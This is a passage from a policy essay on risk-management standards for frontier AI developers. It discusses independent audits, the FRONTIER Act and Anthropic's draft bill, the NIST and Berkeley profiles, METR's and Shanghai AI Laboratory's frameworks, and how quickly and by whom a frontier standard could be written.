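Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord requires independent assessments without defining independence or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator that helped design a company's controls could later assess them. Another could accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Two companies could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

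Desai has a commercial interest in this argument, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But the gap is real. The certification rules already partly address it, since they forbid a certifying body from consulting on the system it audits and set minimum experience for auditors. The Accord could easily have referred to these rules.

Those rules alone would not be enough. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess everything. One recent commercial offering combines SOC 2, an established security audit, with a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. These tests are more frequent than ISO/IEC 42001's yearly surveillance visits, but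 a model can still go from first internal use to public release between two of them.

Anthropic could arguably satisfy the Accord's third layer by keeping its existing certifying body, or by relying on METR, whose staff already work inside the company. METR's work is much closer to the assessment the Accord calls for, but the text accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so each company can choose the kind of scrutiny it prefers.

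### The bills in Congress

The Accord leaves open whether its measures will become law. Congress already has a more demanding bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. IAPP's *A view from DC* traces the bill's central idea to Illinois, whose legislature passed SB 315 earlier in the year. SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but adds mandatory audits by independent third parties, a requirement that the federal draft greatly expanded.

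Obernolte and Trahan's approach depends on the government overseeing the auditors. According to LawAI, a research institute on AI law, their draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year, move it out of NIST and have it administer independent verification organizations. CAISI would then have a role that accreditation bodies play for ISO certificates. It could recognize parts of ISO/IEC 42001 or 42006, or demand something stricter.

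Anthropic circulated a different text to congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that this text would also require outside evaluators to assess a developer's models and practices for catastrophic risk. But the evaluators could certify themselves and would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Gujarat experiment supports that concern, because auditors reported more truthfully once the plants no longer chose and paid them.

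Hashim does not mention the draft referring to any existing standard, and the draft would make it hard to add such a reference later. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If experience showed that evaluators needed qualifications like those in ISO/IEC 42006, or much better ones, Congress would have to pass another law. This is odd for a fast-moving technology, since the usual argument for flexible regulation is that it can adapt.

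The draft's treatment of dangerous models drew even more criticism. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. An evaluator's finding that a model is unacceptable would therefore not be enough to delay its release. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

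Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill put the company's policy proposals into legislative language and was shared with a small number of offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino as saying that it did not contain everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz thought Cimino had offered marginal changes without acknowledging the central problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism. Cimino had conceded that its wording on state laws was not precise enough.

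Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state laws governing frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If Congress passed either in that form, developers would no longer have to describe to California how they use standards, and the state could no longer penalize them for breaking a promise in their California frameworks to follow ISO/IEC 42001.

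## Should frontier developers have a standard of their own?

California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate standards, but nobody wrote the existing AI management standards with frontier models in mind. Standards bodies could respond in three ways:

- **Keep the general standards and interpret them.** ISO/IEC 42001 would stay as it is, with official advice on how its clauses apply to training runs and published weights. Companies that already hold certificates have a reason to prefer this. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, has also been extending its general standards to cover generative AI.
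- **Add a frontier supplement.** Developers would follow a general standard plus extra requirements. A group of mostly Berkeley researchers has written one, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends a similar approach.
- **Write a separate frontier standard.** An American committee has started one, with support from the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies fund.

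### How far interpretation could go

Interpreting the existing standards differently could help most with the problem of scope. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certificate must cover all significant processes relevant to the AI system. Accreditation bodies could announce that training always counts as a significant process when a company sells a model it has trained. The imaginary developer's platform division could then get a certificate only if it included the research division's training runs. This would need no new standard and would add no burden for a hospital.

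NIST's framework recommends that where catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage them. This is about as firm as anything in the developers' own frameworks, though the developer still judges whether such a risk is present.

An official note could explain what "significant changes" means in ISO/IEC 42001, but it could not add requirements the standard lacks, such as a capability threshold or a limit on the risk managers may accept after treatment.

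### The Berkeley profile

A "profile" adapts NIST's general framework to a particular setting. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a profile for developers of the largest models. It keeps NIST's numbering and adds guidance under individual items. A companion document matches the guidance to the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894, so a company that uses either the NIST framework or the ISO standard can see where each addition belongs.

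The profile covers open-weight models, research projects and models that a developer plans to use only internally. It treats nine steps as the minimum and leaves the rest to the developer's judgement.

One of the nine expands an item that NIST calls Manage 1.1. NIST's version asks the organization to determine whether a system achieves its intended purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. This is awkward for a training run, which has no single purpose. Barrett and colleagues tell developers to carry out or update the other eight steps whenever they make a go/no-go decision, especially before a major investment. When the imaginary developer's research division asks for its $144 million training run, the people deciding would therefore need:

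1. an assignment of responsibility, under which the developer handles any risk it is much better placed to handle than its customers are;
2. thresholds for unacceptable risk, such as the score of 40 on the virus test;
3. a list of foreseeable misuses, including help with biological weapons;
4. a judgement on whether the model could cause a catastrophe, for instance through one fault that affects many customers at once;
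5. results from red-teaming, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour (at this point they would have to use earlier or smaller models);
6. a record of important risks that nobody can yet measure;
7. a plan for controls, such as increasing the scale of training in steps and testing after each;
8. a plan for informing users, regulators and others whom the model may affect.

Under the minimal system, the finance department checked only the cost. The sixth item is particularly useful because a company that tracks only what it can measure may overlook hidden misalignment. The seventh reflects evidence that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models are partly visible in smaller ones if researchers measure them differently.

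The profile also recommends that developers release a model in stages before publishing its weights. Barrett and colleagues argue that smaller open models, or better access to information about closed ones, can provide many of the benefits of openness.

The developer could still prepare all eight items, decide that its own thresholds permit the run, and go ahead. The profile is voluntary, so its "minimum" binds nobody unless a law, a contract or a certifiable standard adopts it.

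NIST's Generative AI Profile uses the same method for a wider audience. Its more than 200 suggested actions address risks such as misinformation and cybersecurity weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues incorporated some of these actions into their January 2025 version. The longer list suits a bank setting up a chatbot, which can pick the actions that apply to it. It works less well as a test of a frontier developer, which could carry out most of the actions and still omit the most important ones.

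IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* also favours building on NIST's framework, because companies could adopt that approach most readily. IAPS wants NIST or the Frontier Model Forum to establish consensus on the main categories of safety work.

### Texts written for frontier developers

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that a developer could fill in. It draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and since November 2025 also on California's SB 53. Labels show which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither.

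Under the template, a developer runs quick tests each time effective compute doubles and after each later phase of training. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computation. The developer also tests the model before giving it to new teams, granting it new tools or using it to run significant internal operations.

These triggers are much clearer than "significant changes", but they still leave gaps. Suppose the 100-day run uses computing power at a steady rate and staff test the model on day 25. If training methods stay the same, the total computing power used next doubles on day 50 and then on day 100, so no test takes place between those days. When the research division later extends access from 50 of its own staff to all 400, it can argue that no new team is involved.

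METR's August 2025 version also shows how to attach requirements to separate decisions. One tier covers models that succeed half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company needs security against most thieves, including insiders and the model itself. Before using it internally, the company must argue in writing that the model will not sabotage its work or accelerate AI progress unsafely, and both a governance board and an outside organization must approve the argument. ISO/IEC 42001 has a comparable control only for deployment. Another tier covers models that can help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company would not publish the weights of a model in that tier.

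METR does not believe the template represents the state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The template is a good example of how to organize a frontier standard, but a committee would need other evidence for the thresholds.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a fuller framework that two Chinese organizations, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, released in July 2025 as a model for developers. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight. Its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development or release. One red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, and the framework names tests for it.

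The laboratory has tried the framework on real models, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the results in seven areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had updated the assessment by February, in a paper of the same title. About a year after the first report, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking abilities, so a reassuring result can go out of date quickly.

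The framework's current version, 2.0, sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Although the framework was written specifically for frontier AI, it needed a supplement within a year and a half. Many of its procedures assume that the developer keeps control of the model, so Tse and colleagues wrote their open-weight text as a companion to it.

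The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on parts of the problem. *Frontier Capability Assessments* appeared in April 2025, and by February 2026 the Forum had added reports on thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and cyber risks. These reports draw on the experience of people who run the tests, which a standards committee would badly need. But the Forum describes *Frontier Capability Assessments* as a snapshot of current practice, and a practice can be inadequate even if companies share it.

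### Standards projects now under way

Several bodies are working on related texts, but they are at very different stages.

| Project | Subject | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594202x (United States) | Managing the unique risks of frontier AI | Call for participants, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Testing generative AI | Proposal before SC 42, April 2026 |
| Amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary for generative AI | Draft, 2025 |
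| NIST Zero Draft | Testing and evaluating AI | Outline for comment, September 2025 |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity risks and opportunities from AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| CAISI guidelines | Security of AI agents | Collecting advice, March 2026 |
| International network of AI institutes | Good practice in evaluation | First guidance complete, July 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technical practices for frontier development | Plan announced, October 2026 |
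| TC260 framework (China) | AI safety in general, including agents | Version 3.0, September 2026 |

The American project is the closest to a separate frontier standard. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "fit-for-purpose framework" for the whole risk management process and mentions cyber and biological threats. INCITS, a US committee on information technology standards, is developing the standard. If INCITS finishes it, large developers would have to take account of it when they describe their approach to national standards under SB 53, but they would not have to adopt it.

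SC 42's projects are narrower. Singapore proposed one, a testing standard that covers benchmarks and red-teaming, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The other, a draft from ISO/IEC (2025), adds generative AI to the vocabulary standard. A common way to run a virus test would make developers' results easier to compare, but it would not determine which result should stop a release.

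NIST's projects also cover testing and security. The Frontier Model Forum supports the testing draft in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) and offers its members' expertise on agents in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cyber AI Profiles*, describe the cybersecurity profile as guidance for organizations adopting AI tools, so frontier developers are not its main audience.

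The government institutes are working on good practice rather than formal standards. Their international network has ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The British institute's own plan, described in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), is more directly relevant to training. The institute observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It wants to work out practices with industry that could later inform formal standards, and it does not seek to make the practices mandatory.

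With so many projects, some duplication is likely. Ziosi and colleagues warn that uncoordinated efforts could leave developers unsure which guidance applies where. A developer that trains in California and sells in Europe might have to describe one virus test in three formats. A shared testing standard would help reduce that repetition, whichever of the three options prevails.

### Can a standard keep up?

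ISO reviews its standards about every five years. The vocabulary standard dates from 2022, and the draft that adds generative AI came three years later. Developers revise their policies much more often. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 and had another version in force by July. METR published versions of its template in April, August and November 2025. A company that revised its framework every four months would produce about 15 versions between two ISO reviews.

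This is a serious objection to writing particular tests and scores into a standard. Z.ai more than doubled its score on ExploitBench in about two months, and a committee that had already chosen a threshold might have had to start again. The objection is much weaker against requirements about how a company makes decisions, such as a rule that the team seeking a release may not approve the remaining risk. That rule would still make sense after models improved at biology.

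A committee could put the lasting requirements in a main text and the tests in an annex that it updates twice a year. Auditors would have to use the latest annex at each visit, because the annex would change six times during the life of a three-year certificate. A drawback of frequent updates is that companies need time to prepare tests and auditors need time to learn them.

Standards bodies can work faster than ISO's usual schedule suggests. China's cybersecurity standards committee, National Technical Committee 260, has issued a new edition of its framework every year since 2024. The latest, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has an appendix on managing the risks of agents and warns about AI that improves itself. But the framework gives general advice, which is probably easier to agree on than requirements that an auditor can enforce.

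The EU's Code instead requires a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) expects the AI Office to update the meaning of that term periodically. The requirement can then change without a new text, but only if an authority is willing to decide which practices no longer qualify. A certifying body that depends on the developer's fees would be poorly suited to making that decision.

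### Who should write it?

Consensus takes time partly because many people have a say. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended SC 42's meeting in April, including some from the United States, Britain and China. Chinese developers could dismiss an American standard as a foreign rule more easily than one their own national body had helped to write.

The Code shows that consultation need not take years. Campos reports that drafting it took about ten months, with four drafts and more than ten workshops with model providers. Nine expert chairs ran the process, so they did not need every participant to agree. The Code has less international authority than an ISO standard, and Meta had not signed it by August 2025. But if every large developer must agree to a text, it may be no stricter than the least careful developer will accept.

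A small expert group could write a full draft and then submit it to a standards body. NIST's Zero Drafts are meant to work this way. The standards body could still weaken the draft, but only by changing specific requirements, which outsiders could compare with the original.

Expertise is harder to spread. Campos points out that few people understand frontier AI and even fewer know how to manage its risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, also recognizes that companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. But those companies would have to follow the standard they helped write. If the imaginary developer's biologist sat on the committee and knew that its next model would score 48, the company would have a reason to push for a threshold of 50.

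Company staff should contribute to the standard. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that Google accidentally penalized a model's reasoning, for example, and a committee without such knowledge might write tests that nobody can run. Company experts could supply evidence and comment on drafts, and people with no financial interest in the outcome could choose the thresholds and publish their reasons.

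There are more such people than there were a few years ago. Britain's AI Security Institute has attracted leading technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so its knowledge depends partly on their goodwill. Independence can also be temporary. After their work on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI. Another writer now works for the California office that receives developers' risk summaries.

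Some people see industry leadership as an advantage. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary commitment by the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation. Self-regulation can begin sooner, but Coglianese and Lazer's model suggests that it is least reliable for costly decisions such as abandoning a training run.

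### Is it too early?

*Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma for policymakers. If they act too soon, they may entrench ineffective rules, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Setting a standard too early can do damage. Before gpt-oss, developers usually checked whether a model refused harmful requests. A model could have passed a standard based on that check even if anyone could remove its refusals. Companies might also have been slower to try OpenAI's stronger test if a cheaper one already earned them a certificate.

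Experts also disagree about what a threshold should measure. In comments on a draft NIST guide, GovAI asked that the guide allow thresholds based on capabilities and adequate safeguards. It argued that a developer should not decide whether to deploy a model by comparing the estimated probability and severity of harm with a fixed limit. Campos and colleagues, by contrast, derive capability thresholds from a tolerable level of risk. A committee could require developers to explain how their thresholds relate to harm, but it could not yet tell them the correct way to convert one into the other.

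Waiting also has a drawback, because companies don't all follow the good practices that already exist. Campos complains that they pick different ones and that no company is best at everything. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds, for instance, that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks while most others do not. A standard could bring weaker companies up to the level of existing good practice without any new science.

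How ready a requirement is depends on what it asks for:

| Possible requirement | Could a committee write it now? |
|---|---|
| Include training and internal use in the management system | Yes, because it needs no measurement of danger |
| Have someone outside the project approve a large training run | Yes, though the committee would have to define "large" |
| Test at set points during training | Yes for the timing, while the tests themselves will keep changing |
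| Test open weights after trying to remove their safeguards | Mostly, though it is hard to specify how much effort the testers should make |
| Apply one capability threshold for help with viruses | Only provisionally, because the link between test scores and real harm is uncertain |
| Keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below a fixed limit | A government could choose the limit, but developers could not yet show that they met it |

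A short supplement to ISO/IEC 42001 could cover the organizational requirements and use the existing certification system, much as ISO 19443 adapts ISO 9001 for nuclear suppliers. Keeping these requirements out of the main standard would also spare hospitals and banks from rules about training runs they will never carry out. The supplement would have to use "shall" for the requirements, or the imaginary developer could treat them as advice and keep its minimal system.
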